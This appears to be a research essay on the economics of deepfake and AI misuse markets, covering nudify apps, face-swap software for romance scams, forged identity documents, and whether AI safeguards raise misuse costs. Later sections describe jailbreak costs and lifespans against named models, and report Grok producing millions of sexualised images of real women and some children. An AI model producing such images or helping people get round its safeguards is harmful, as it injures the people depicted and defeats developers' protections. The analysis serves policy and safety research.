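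LoRAs also make it hard to tell which requests are sexual. Ghosh and colleagues classed only 24 of the 323 real-person bounties as "not safe for work", but they relied on the example pictures requesters had uploaded. A requester can upload photographs of a fully dressed actress, receive a LoRA of her and then use it to make nude images of her, so the number of bounties with a sexual purpose is likely to be higher than 24. Another sign of this is that 289 of the 323 bounties were for women and 31 for men.

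The most active fifth of users who requested content depicting real people posted 56% of those bounties, compared with 49% for adult bounties in general. Closer checks on frequent requesters would catch a good share of the bounties for real people, but less active users posted the other 44%.

Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but the requests continued, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. They do not compare the numbers before and after the ban, so it may still have reduced the requests. The site also had a notice for real-person bounties, which said that only work-safe images were allowed and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. It appeared on 86% of the real-person bounties classed as safe, but on only 58% of the sexual ones.

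In four cases, the requester claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. One requester said the woman in the pictures was his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request. Civitai had no way to check this, and the woman could object only if she happened to find the page.

### Hiring a freelancer on an ordinary website

Fiverr, a marketplace where 3.5 million active buyers hire freelancers for jobs such as logo design, prohibits sexual content and deepfakes. Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman (*From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*) searched it in late 2025 with phrases such as "AI NSFW" and "spicy AI content", and followed links to related listings. They used a language model to sort the results and confirmed 593 listings for AI-generated adult material.

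One typical seller offered photorealistic images of "a person" from $15. Customers could send a reference photograph "for accuracy", and the seller told them to ask for adult versions by private message. Of the 593 listings, 82.8% advertised a service that could produce a deepfake, such as face swapping or work from a customer's photograph. About a fifth offered to train a custom model or LoRA. The most expensive package cost $600.

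Many of these sellers probably did not expect to make nude images of real women. More than half of the listings mentioned OnlyFans, a site where people sell adult content to subscribers, and a common service was to create a fictional "AI influencer" whose pictures the customer could sell there. This may deceive subscribers, but it doesn't require a real person's likeness. Only 1.4% of the listings explicitly asked for photographs of real people. The researchers placed no orders, so the number of sellers who would make sexual images of a real person could be anywhere from about eight to about 490.

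A buyer on MrDeepFakes had to find the forum, judge a stranger's work and often pay in cryptocurrency. In twelve of the sampled requests, buyers asked sellers for a portfolio. A Fiverr page shows the price, the seller's country and joining date, and reviews from earlier customers. Dawoud and colleagues argue that a mainstream venue makes the service easier to find and buy, and also makes it look legitimate. Much of that apparent legitimacy must come from the venue's own reputation, because 55% of the adult listings had never made a sale and so had no customer reviews. Reviews also don't protect the person depicted, since a customer who got what they ordered will leave a good one.

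Three-quarters of the sellers of adult content had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28% of sellers in its ordinary AI categories. The researchers suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes may have contributed, as sign-ups rose most in July, August and November. The join dates are weak evidence for this, because if Fiverr removes forbidden listings when it finds them, most of those still online at any moment will be new, whether or not the trade is growing. Selling imaginary influencers is also a different business from making videos of actresses, so the new sellers are not obviously replacing the old ones.

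Dawoud and colleagues estimated each seller's income by multiplying the basic price by the total number of reviews and pending orders. Among sellers with at least one sale, the median was $60, the mean $575 and the highest $33,660. Together, these sellers had earned an estimated total of roughly $150,000 since they joined. The real figure is probably higher, because not every customer leaves a review and some buy more than the basic package.

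### Credits, referrals and resale

Nudify apps let buyers use an automated website instead of dealing with a seller. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 of these apps in July 2024, recording what they advertised without uploading any photographs. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Half offered to show the person in a sexual act, and only half mentioned that the user should have the person's consent.

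In an article for USENIX, the computing association that published their study, the team put the average cost on these sites at $0.64, apparently per image, compared with $87.50 for a MrDeepFakes video. They attribute this 137-fold difference to a collapse in the barriers to making deepfakes. Part of the gap exists because a custom video takes a person hours or days to make and an automated still image does not. But a still may be good enough for a buyer who only wants to humiliate someone.

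Few customers start by paying 64 cents. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI Undressing Apps*, 26 of the 29 apps had a free trial or a free tier, but only six sold single images or small bundles of credits. Customers usually try the app for free, then buy a subscription or a larger bundle and use it one picture at a time. The operator is paid before it does the work, and the customer has to trust that the credits will keep their value.

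Users of nudify apps can lose their credits. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tracked mentions of 54 of these apps in six Reddit communities from June to November 2025. In October, the most discussed app changed its terms so that it could end its rewards scheme and remove credits from accounts at will. Most later mentions of it came from users complaining that their credits had disappeared.

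These apps find customers by rewarding people who refer them. ISD describes affiliate programmes in which outsiders earn a commission for sending visitors or paying users to a site through a link that identifies the sender. Around two-thirds of the apps that Tech Policy Press describes had a referral programme. One app on Reddit gave users two free credits whenever a friend bought some. Credits use only a little computing time, so giving them away is a cheap way for the operator to advertise.

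Referral schemes also turn customers into promoters. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned a nudify app. Two-thirds of them contained a referral link, and only one contained the word "consent". Some users agreed to click on each other's links, and one post about an undressing bot attracted more than 380 replies with links. The average promoter posted a link only 2.4 times, so banning one promoter removes very few links.

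Mentions of the leading app fell sharply after it changed its terms, which suggests that people had promoted it for the rewards. But the operator also took away credits they already had, and that alone could have made them leave. Some moved to other apps.

Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold their highest-paying customers access through an API, the same sort of connection that dark AI services use to reach a mainstream chatbot. These customers can resell the service under another name without needing their own model or a powerful computer. The sites allow this, whereas OpenAI does not allow dark AI services to use its models.

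Resale makes the market look more crowded than it is. Several competing apps may be sending photographs to the same supplier, which would keep running if one of the apps closed. Nobody has published a count of independent suppliers.

### Are the apps making $36 million a year?

The most widely quoted estimate of this market's size comes from Indicator, an outlet that investigates online deception. The news site Thred reports that Indicator studied 85 nudify sites and estimated their combined revenue at about $36 million a year. Indicator based the estimate on traffic because it did not have the sites' financial records.

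An estimate of this kind multiplies the number of visits in a year by the share that lead to a purchase and the average amount spent. Thred reports 18.5 million visitors "in the last 6 months". If that is the six-month total, it implies 37 million a year, and revenue would have to average 97 cents per visitor to match the estimate. If 18.5 million was the monthly average, there were 222 million visits a year, and the required average falls to 16 cents per visit.

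The table shows annual revenue under both readings. Nobody has measured the purchase rates or amounts, so the table uses assumed values to show how revenue changes with them.

| Traffic | 0.5% of visits buy, $10 each | 1% buy, $20 each | 2% buy, $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million visits a year | $1.9 million | $7.4 million | $22 million |
| 222 million visits a year | $11 million | $44 million | $133 million |

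Indicator's figure fits comfortably in the second row. To reach $36 million from 37 million visits, nearly one visit in 20 would have to end in a $20 purchase. That seems high for websites that nearly all let people try the product for free, so the monthly reading is more likely.

Even if traffic is held fixed, the highest result in that row is 12 times the lowest. Purchase rates are the weakest part of the estimate, because only the site operators and their payment companies know them. Traffic is also uncertain, for the same reasons as with the seized booter sites. The $36 million excludes apps that run on Telegram, and it is revenue before the operators pay for computing, card processing and referral commissions.

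Another check on the $36 million figure is the number of images it would buy, which at $0.64 each is about 56 million a year. That is a large number but not an implausible one for sites with hundreds of millions of visits, and subscribers may not use everything they pay for.

The estimate is good enough for a rough comparison of earnings. Even the lowest figure in the table, $1.9 million, is more than ten times what the Fiverr sellers appear to have earned since they joined, and about 70 times the combined rewards on all Civitai bounties. MrDeepFakes may have earned more than either of those, but its income is unknown.

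### What happens when nobody pays

People pay for sexual deepfakes even though others make them for strangers free of charge. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan thread between June and November 2025. They identified 17,702 requests for a fake and found that only 62 of them, or 0.4%, received one.

They counted a request as fulfilled if a reply shared an image, a video or a resource such as a LoRA. Cui and colleagues studied a different 4chan board a few months later and found that 22.6% of requests succeeded. The table lists both alongside the other venues.

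| Venue | Paid? | Requests | Share answered | What counted as an answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan thread | No | 17,702 | 0.4% | A reply sharing media or a resource | Medeiros and colleagues |
| 4chan request board | No | 16,876 | 22.6% | A fake of the same person anywhere in the thread | Cui and colleagues |
| MrDeepFakes | No | 411 | 72.9% | Any reply | Han and colleagues |
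| MrDeepFakes | Yes | 830 | 94.7% | Any reply | Han and colleagues |
| Civitai | Yes | 4,847 | 84.1% | The requester awarded the bounty | Ghosh and colleagues |

Much of the gap between the two 4chan figures must come from how they were measured. For ethical reasons, Medeiros and colleagues did not look at any images. They relied on software that read the text of each post, and it missed many labels. They also didn't count a fake if its maker posted it without replying to the request. Other users reacted to 7,365 of the requests, and about 42% of all posts in the thread contained an image or video, so it seems unlikely that only 62 requests received one. The paper's monthly figures don't match its total either. They show 100 to 200 requests a month, but 17,702 requests over five and a half months is more than 3,000 a month.

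Cui and colleagues matched faces, which catches answers that nobody marked as replies. This method can also wrongly count a fake of a popular actress that someone would have posted anyway. The board they studied exists for requests, whereas people in the other thread mostly shared and discussed what they had made. The true success rate for that thread is probably well above 0.4%, but on either measure most people who asked for a free fake did not get one.

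This helps explain what the $87.50 was for. On MrDeepFakes, paid requests got their first reply after a median of 16 hours, compared with five days for free ones. These figures only compare the attention each kind of request attracted, since a reply is not a finished video. People who offered money could expect a seller to contact them, while those who didn't depended on a maker liking the idea.

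Makers who work for free may still set conditions. Cui and colleagues identified 61 regular makers on the board they studied, who produced about a fifth of its fakes. Some took requests only for private individuals, or only for women of a particular race. Some told requesters they would have a better chance if they named the woman and explained how they knew her. Requesters who did so attached her identity to the image in a public thread. Other makers used their free work as a portfolio and left contact details for private commissions, which usually carried a fee.

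Instead of paying, people can learn to make deepfakes themselves. In the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to do this, and experienced members posted guides and answered questions. Among the few users who kept a name, 71 first took part in other ways and then began posting fakes during the study. Forty of them had interacted with someone who taught or shared tools before they began.

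Medeiros and colleagues conclude that the community is better at passing on skills than at delivering pictures, and they recommend action against the teachers. The figures only loosely support this conclusion. People who have already decided to make deepfakes will look for advice, and the paper does not report how many users got the same help and never posted anything. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the 71 may not be typical. Action against the teachers may also have limited effect, because a guide, like a LoRA, remains useful after its author has gone.

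## What can fraudsters buy in voice clones, face swaps and forged documents?

A fraudster can justify paying far more for a deepfake than someone who wants a sexual one, because a single victim may repay the cost many times over. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Yet researchers who look for people selling voice clones and fake video calls to fraudsters find surprisingly few.

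Fraudsters mainly use three products to pass as somebody else. A cloned voice imitates a particular person in a phone call or voice message. A live face swap replaces the caller's face during a video call. Forged identity documents, sometimes with a matching video of a face, help criminals open accounts in false names. There is good evidence that face swaps and forged documents are sold, but very little that voice clones are.

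The most often quoted price for deepfakes dates from 2023, when the security company Kaspersky reported in *20k for a one-minute video* that they cost from $300 to $20,000 per minute on darknet forums, depending on complexity and quality. The announcement doesn't include a typical price, the number of advertisements or evidence that anybody paid. It also covers very different jobs, from sexual videos made for revenge to fake celebrity broadcasts that promise to double any cryptocurrency viewers send.

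Prices on MrDeepFakes ran from $1 to $1,500, but the average was $87.50. The range is a poor guide to typical prices because it depends only on the cheapest and most expensive posts.

### Live face swaps and Haotian AI

Scammers swapped faces on live calls before they had a specialist supplier. Belshaw's *Real-time deepfake videos for fun and exploitation* quotes a WIRED report on the Yahoo Boys, a loose network of mostly West African scammers who swapped faces using phones and a face-swapping app. By April 2025, fraudsters could change their race, facial hair and voice during a call with very little effort, according to 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here*.

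Haotian AI is a Chinese-language face-swapping program. Burgess, Newman and Yang report in *The ultra-realistic AI face swapping platform driving romance scams* that its makers sell it on Telegram and have marketed it to "pig-butchering" scammers, who win a victim's trust over weeks or months before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. The program works with messaging apps such as WhatsApp and WeChat, and users can adjust about 50 facial details, including cheekbone size.

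Haotian advertises a price of $1,998 a year, plus $498 for a custom face, according to *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The buyer also needs a powerful graphics card. Most of the underlying technology is open-source, so customers are paying for ease of use and technical support.

A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* obtained a copy of Haotian's program and watched another person wear his face on a live Microsoft Teams call. The illusion held even when the other person pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. Huxiu adds that the sellers needed only a selfie and had the reporter's face ready the same day, and that Xception, an older deepfake detection model, classified nearly all samples of Haotian's output as real.

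Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that four wallets linked to Haotian had received at least $3.9 million, according to the WIRED article by Burgess and colleagues. Some of the money came from wallets with alleged links to fraud and other crimes, and almost half of the payments had ties to a scam marketplace under US sanctions.

Huxiu puts total revenue at more than $4 million since October 2023, from nearly 2,000 buyers. One version of its headline calls this annual revenue, but the total covers more than two and a half years. The average is about $2,000 per buyer, almost exactly the price of one year's use. If the buyer count was made independently of the revenue figure, this suggests that buyers pay the advertised price and seldom renew. But someone may have estimated the count by dividing revenue by the price, in which case the match is not evidence of either.

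Haotian's main customers appear to be scam compounds, large sites in Southeast Asia where criminal groups run online fraud, often using captive workers. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* describes the company as one of thousands of sellers on Huione Guarantee, a guarantee marketplace that served these groups.

Compounds also hire people to appear on camera. *Models are applying to be the face of AI scams*, a WIRED video, draws on dozens of recruitment videos and job advertisements on Telegram. Applicants from Turkey, Russia, Ukraine and several Asian countries offered to work as "AI models", who make deepfake video calls to victims all day, or as "real face" models. According to AI Directory's summary of WIRED's reporting, some advertisements promised $5,000 to $6,000 a month. Actual pay may be lower, since groups that trick people into working for them have good reason to exaggerate what they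 offer.

If the pay is real, a model costs at least 30 times as much per year as a Haotian subscription. Someone still has to sit in front of the camera and be charming, but with the software that performer doesn't have to resemble the person in the photographs, and a colleague can take over the same face if the performer leaves. Scammers who work alone can also rent a performer through subscription services in English, Russian and Turkish.

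### OnlyFake and the price of an identity

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges have to check who their customers are ("know your customer", or KYC). Many let a new customer send a photograph of a passport or driving licence. A forger therefore only needs to produce a convincing image, without printing a physical document.

OnlyFake, a website that sold images of forged documents, is the best documented case. Its creator, a Ukrainian named Yuriy Nazarenko, described how it began in an interview for *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026). At first he edited passport scans by hand in Photoshop, and a good one could take him a week. He then made templates, and later a website that filled them in with the details a customer typed. He added generative AI only after that.

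*Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the interview, explains that the AI generated faces and backgrounds, such as a table on which the document appeared to lie. Nazarenko got the templates by offering money on Telegram for good scans of real documents. Rivals attacked his site and tried to steal the templates, which suggests that they were the hardest part of the business to copy. Although the press called OnlyFake an AI forger, US prosecutors did not mention AI when they announced the case.

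OnlyFake sold forged documents for about $15 each. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and could buy packs of up to 1,000 at a discount. They could order driving licences for all 50 US states and passports for about 56 other countries, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*.

The documents worked at least some of the time. In 2024 Cox used one to open an account at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Former employees said OKX then tightened its checks. That February a group of United Nations experts wrote to OnlyFake that North Korean IT workers were using its documents to get jobs under false names. The workers needed the documents to register with freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment services. Nazarenko refused to give the experts the information they asked for.

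The FBI began making test purchases in May 2024 and received fake US passports, driving licences and a Social Security card. Nazarenko had been cashing out his cryptocurrency through an exchange account in his own name. He was arrested in Romania, which extradited him to the United States in September 2025. In February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit identity document fraud, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. He also agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site.

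Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that a judge in June 2026 considered the year OnlyFake's creator had already spent in custody enough punishment. Immigration authorities held him for two more months before deporting him in August.

The official figures probably understate how many documents OnlyFake made. Prosecutors say it made at least 10,000, but at $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in only $150,000, and its operator forfeited $1.2 million. Earning that much at $15 each would take 80,000 sales, or more if many customers bought in bulk at a discount. Part of the difference could come from a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency after customers paid.

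A competitor, VerifTools, charged even less. SecurityWeek reports that it offered documents from $9 and that undercover agents used it to buy fake New Mexico driving licences. Customers uploaded a photograph and typed in false details. The FBI and Dutch police seized the site in August 2025. teiss' *FBI and Dutch police dismantle VerifTools marketplace for fake IDs* reports that the FBI estimated its proceeds at about $6.4 million, while the Dutch estimate was at least €1.3 million. The Dutch figure is a minimum, so both could be right. Cyber Daily's *US and Dutch authorities seize fake ID marketplace VerifTools* (2025) reports that the site seemed to be back soon after the seizure.

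Some account checks require a live video of the customer's face as well as a picture of a document. Criminals in Shandong, in eastern China, got past such checks by using AI to turn photographs into videos of the person blinking and moving their head, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026). They bought the photographs, along with people's names and identity numbers, for less than $2 a profile. Police say the group registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts on social media and video apps.

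The group's customers bought finished accounts and may never have known that a deepfake was involved. A count of people selling deepfake videos would therefore have missed the operation. Haotian has also entered this business, introducing a service in April 2026 for getting past banks' face checks, according to Huxiu. There are no public figures on how many people have bought it or how often it works.

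### Why hardly anyone sells voice clones

Voice cloning gets a lot of attention, but there is little evidence that much of it is sold to fraudsters. *Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025), a report by the security company TEHTRIS, lists voice synthesis among the services on offer to criminals. But when Hughes and colleagues searched underground forums for talk about AI, they found only a small and steady number of threads about voice cloning. The threads about using it to defraud companies or the public mostly repeated news stories, with no real discussion of anyone succeeding.

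Romance scammers were further along, though they disagreed about how well cloned voices worked. One forum user wrote in early 2025 that they ran a fake online persona and that answering messages in a cloned voice made people trust them. When a few customers wanted more proof, the user faked a photograph or, rarely, a live video call. The user had spent money on a computer and then on software, and carried out the deception themselves.

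An illegal seller has little to offer a fraudster who wants only a basic voice clone. Companies legally sell voice cloning for audiobooks, dubbing and people who are losing the ability to speak, and anyone can download open voice models for free. The tools need only five seconds of recorded speech, according to Saleem (2026) in *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000*. A criminal seller who charges much more than the legal price therefore has to provide something extra, such as anonymity, technical help or a voice that changes during a live call.

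Voice companies also find it hard to recognise a criminal request from its wording. A request for a nude picture of a named woman or a passport in a false name is suspicious in itself, but a script in which the speaker has had an accident and needs money could come from a radio play. Unless the company asks for proof that the person whose voice is being cloned has agreed, a fraudster can use the service as an ordinary paying customer.

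Illegal sellers face less competition in forged documents because no legitimate company offers them, but that advantage may be shrinking. Huxiu reports that OpenAI found a Cambodian scam network using ChatGPT to make fake passports and legal notices. A passport that only has to convince a victim can be much cruder than one that has to satisfy a bank, so specialist forgers may lose the customers who need to fool victims before they lose those who need to fool banks.

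### Where are the missing sales?

The table shows how much money the three documented sellers took.

| Seller | Product | Advertised price | Money received | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haotian AI | Live face swaps | $1,998 a year | At least $3.9 million | Traced cryptocurrency payments |
| OnlyFake | Images of identity documents | About $15 each | $1.2 million | Amount forfeited after a guilty plea |
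| VerifTools | Images of identity documents | From $9 each | €1.3 million or more (Dutch police); $6.4 million (FBI) | Police estimates |

Even with the FBI's figure for VerifTools, the total is less than $12 million over several years. In 2025 alone, the losses in AI-related complaints to the FBI were more than 70 times that amount.

Some of this gap is only apparent. The FBI counts complaints that mention AI, and victims can miss its use or wrongly suspect it. More than $632 million of the losses came from investment fraud, in which criminals often use fake videos of celebrities or executives. A fraudster can show one such video to thousands of people, so very few purchases can cause a lot of harm.

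The tools are also cheap compared with what they help to steal. A year of Haotian with one custom face costs about $2,500, while the average victim loses $40,000, or 16 times as much. If 2,000 buyers each used the program on one such victim, they would steal $80 million in total. The most profitable cases are far larger. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom call with a fake prime minister of Singapore that helped criminals take $3.8 million from one person.

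Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge suggest that they saw so little because this kind of fraud belongs to more professional groups than the ones on their forums. Those groups might buy from sellers in closed channels or make what they need themselves.

Di Girolamo (2026) provides the best test of the first possibility in *Deceptive by Design*, a report for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates organised crime and conflict. He and a reporter from the Associated Press interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, then examined two sets of software the scammers used. One, KT Smart Translation, translates chats with victims in more than 100 languages and includes a GPT-4 chatbot that can help a scammer pose as an expert. The other, 007TG, was a family of 13 products for running large numbers of social media accounts, with a tool for monitoring the scammers' computer screens.

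Professional groups were therefore buying AI tools from outside suppliers, who made little effort to hide. 007TG had at least 13 Telegram channels until it shut down in December 2025, and Haotian also found its customers on Telegram. KT advertised on at least six near-identical websites, with testimonials from customers who were probably invented. 007TG and KT both presented their products as help for Chinese businesses expanding abroad. Someone who read Chinese and knew which channels to look in could easily find these sellers, but the Cambridge team had searched hacking forums with English keywords.

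This weakens the Cambridge team's argument that real gains from AI would have produced a visible trade on the forums. A trade in AI for fraud did appear, but it developed around the scam compounds. The team's finding still holds for the small-time criminals who use the forums.

There is also good evidence that fraud groups do this work themselves. The Shandong group made its own videos, the Yahoo Boys did their own face swaps, and the compounds recruited their own performers. Many groups probably do both, buying software from a company like Haotian and hiring people to use it.

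Neither the KT and 007TG investigation nor the reporting on Haotian reveals a separate trade in cloned voices. One may exist where researchers haven't looked, but the simpler explanation is that fraudsters clone voices with the same tools as everyone else, and either pay legitimate software companies or pay nothing.

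## Do safeguards on AI models raise the price of misuse?

Fraudsters rarely pay criminals for voice clones because they can make their own with ordinary software. AI developers try to make other kinds of misuse harder to carry out without hiring someone. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts that break the rules. None of these safeguards stops everyone, so their value depends on how much they add to the cost of misuse and how many people that deters.

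### Buying or doing it yourself

Suppose that a seller charges a price p, and that finding the seller and placing the order costs the buyer another h in time and trouble. A fraction f of sellers take the money and deliver nothing. Each attempt then costs p + h and succeeds with probability 1 − f, so a buyer who keeps trying needs 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. The expected cost of one successful job is:

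(p + h) / (1 − f)

Commissioning the job makes sense only if this is less than the job is worth to the buyer and less than s, the money, time and effort needed to learn how to do it and then do it without a seller. Even when the tools are free, s can be high, which is why people on MrDeepFakes paid for videos on a forum full of free tutorials.

If a job is priced at $20, the trouble of ordering it is worth $5 and half of sellers cheat, a successful job costs the buyer $50 on average. A buyer who could do it alone for $40 will do so. If only one seller in five cheats, the average cost falls to $31.25 even though the price is still $20, and the same buyer will place an order if the job is worth that much to them. Buying is cheaper for this buyer when fewer than 37.5% of sellers cheat.

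Lin and colleagues paid ten sellers of dark AI services, and three never delivered. At that rate, buyers would pay on average 43% more than the advertised price to get a working service, not counting the time they waste.

The formula is a simplification, since a buyer who loses money once may give up instead of trying another seller. It can include some risks that have no stated price. Fear of blackmail by the seller raises h, and fear that a developer will report suspicious requests to the police raises s.

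### How safeguards can create a market

When a model refuses a request, doing the job without a seller takes more work, because the user has to find a jailbreak or set up a different model. Sellers have more work too, but usually less per job, since they can reuse one solution for many customers. They can therefore charge users for saving them the extra work.

The table uses invented prices to show what happens as safeguards get stronger. In this hypothetical example, 1,000 people each want a certain harmful image, and the value they place on it is spread evenly from $0 to $100. One seller in five cheats, and placing an order takes effort equivalent to losing $5.

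| Safeguards | Cost of doing it yourself | Cost of buying | People who get the image | Images bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | At least $6.25 | 990 | 0 |
| Moderate | $40 | $31.25 (price $20) | 688 | 688 |
| Strong | $150 | $81.25 (price $60) | 188 | 188 |

Without safeguards there is no market, because getting an image from a seller, even for free, would involve more trouble and disappointment than making it oneself. With moderate safeguards, buyers commission 688 images, and the safeguards prevent another 302. If the developer dropped the safeguards, the market would vanish but misuse would rise by 44%. An observer who could see only the market would miss that rise and might blame the safeguards for a new form of crime.

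A shrinking market can therefore mean that misuse has become either too expensive or free. In reality people differ in skill, so some would make the image themselves even in the second row, but the ambiguity remains.

### What a jailbreak costs and how long it lasts

Forum members had early success with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks seldom lasted more than a week. Hughes and colleagues report that some lasted only days, and that many members thought DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter safeguards than its American rivals. Some members turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models on their own computers. These jailbreaks keep working because no developer can update the model, but members found the models slower, much less capable and demanding to run. By 2026, jailbreaks for mainstream models had become more elaborate.

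These complaints are credible, since forum members gain little by exaggerating their own failures. But developers can read the forums too, so people with a working jailbreak have good reason to keep quiet about it, and private jailbreaks may last longer than public ones.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on four leading models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas (cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon). They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6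 Sol.

Experts did much better than random search on the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. Of the experts' 500 combinations, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok, compared with 6% for random search, and 231 were universal against Gemini. Again, none were universal against the other two models. A buyer without this expertise has good reason to hire someone who has it.

The dollar figures are laboratory estimates of search costs, and nobody offered a jailbreak for sale at those prices. A criminal would first have to build something like the team's toolkit. The tests did not cover fraud or sexual images, and they left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, so Claude and GPT may have universal jailbreaks that the team did not find.

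Even so, the estimates help show why it matters how long a jailbreak lasts. For a seller who uses it for ten jobs a day, a jailbreak that costs $278 to find adds 31 cents to the cost of each job if it lasts 90 days, about $4 if it lasts a week, and about $9 if it lasts three days. Someone who wants only one job done and has to find the jailbreak alone bears the whole $278.

Hughes and colleagues argue that even safeguards that are fairly easy to bypass can prevent criminals from building large automated operations, by repeatedly adding cost and delay. The economics only partly support this. A big seller can spread the cost of a jailbreak over more sales than a small one, but it also loses more income when the jailbreak suddenly fails, and heavy use probably gets a jailbreak noticed sooner.

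Buyers and sellers can also switch models when one refuses them, as Timm and colleagues point out. The cheapest model that can do the job therefore sets the cost of misuse, and stronger safeguards on Claude make no difference to the cost of a job that a jailbroken Grok can do equally well.

### Can prices measure safeguards?

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for forbidden images as a rough measure of how well some safeguards work. Nobody would pay for these images if anybody could get them from an ordinary chatbot. A market for them therefore suggests that safeguards are stopping some people from getting them that way, and a rising price would suggest that safeguards are stopping more people.

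In an advertisement from the second quarter of 2023, for example, a seller offered to undress any woman in a photograph, using an AI that the seller and three partners had supposedly created. The advertised price was $1 for one picture, $8 for ten and $75 for 90.

In July 2024, about a year after the $1 advertisement, the nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues examined charged an average of $0.64. This 36% difference doesn't show that safeguards weakened, because it compares one forum seller with 20 websites. The $1 price may also have had little to do with the safeguards on any mainstream chatbot if the seller really had built the AI or had adapted an open-weight model.

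Several other changes can move prices.

| Change | Likely effect on advertised price | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards on the model that sellers use | Up | Down |
| Cheaper computing | Down | Up |
| Better-quality results | Up, if buyers will pay more for them | Up |
| More competition between sellers | Down | Up |
| Better open-weight models | Down | Up |
| More scammers | Down, if they undercut real sellers | Down |

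If cheaper computing, more competition or better open models lower the price, the fall correctly indicates that misuse has become easier, but the safeguards may be as strong as ever. Better quality and scams are more misleading, because they move price and misuse in the same direction. Suppose that scammers drive the advertised price down from $20 to $10 while the share of sellers who cheat rises from 20% to 70%. If each attempt still involves $5 of trouble, the average cost of a successful job rises from $31.25 to $50, but anyone tracking advertisements would see only that the price had halved. The wave of fake offers of Claude access that Hughes and colleagues saw in 2026 could distort a price index in this way.

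It would be more informative to compare the prices of services that depend on a particular mainstream model with the prices of services that sell the same thing using an open-weight model. Cheaper computing should lower both. If prices at the services using the mainstream model jumped relative to the others soon after its developer tightened safeguards, the safeguards would be the likely cause.

To make the comparison, researchers need to know which model each service uses and how many sellers cheat. Finding out how many cheat requires test purchases, so the method suits chatbots and accounts better than the fake nudes for which Hughes and colleagues proposed it.

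### When Grok made the images for free

A price index is not useful when misuse is free. At the end of 2025, X users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter it, and Grok's account then posted the result publicly. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the tool was free, with daily limits. Many users asked it to undress women. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that they did not need a jailbreak because simple requests worked.

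On 31 December, Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

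The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and found that about 65% were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. The three million estimate is higher partly because it covers men and children as well as women, and a slightly longer period. It also counts images of people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the images were less explicit than those from a nudify app.

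Even the lower estimate, 1.8 million images, works out at 200,000 a day. MrDeepFakes hosted a total of 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though each video took far more work to make. At the nudify sites' average price of $0.64 an image, the 1.8 million Grok images would have cost about $1.15 million. Many of the people who asked Grok for an image would probably not have paid $0.64 for it.

Weak safeguards explain only part of the surge. Users had been asking Grok to undress people throughout December, and on 28 December its account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. The number of images rose 14-fold only after Musk's post showed a huge audience what the tool could do. In terms of the formula, the post made it easier to find out where to go, and without effective safeguards users faced few other obstacles.

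X made two main changes. On 8 or 9 January it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which lawmakers and victims called "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). In mid-January it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

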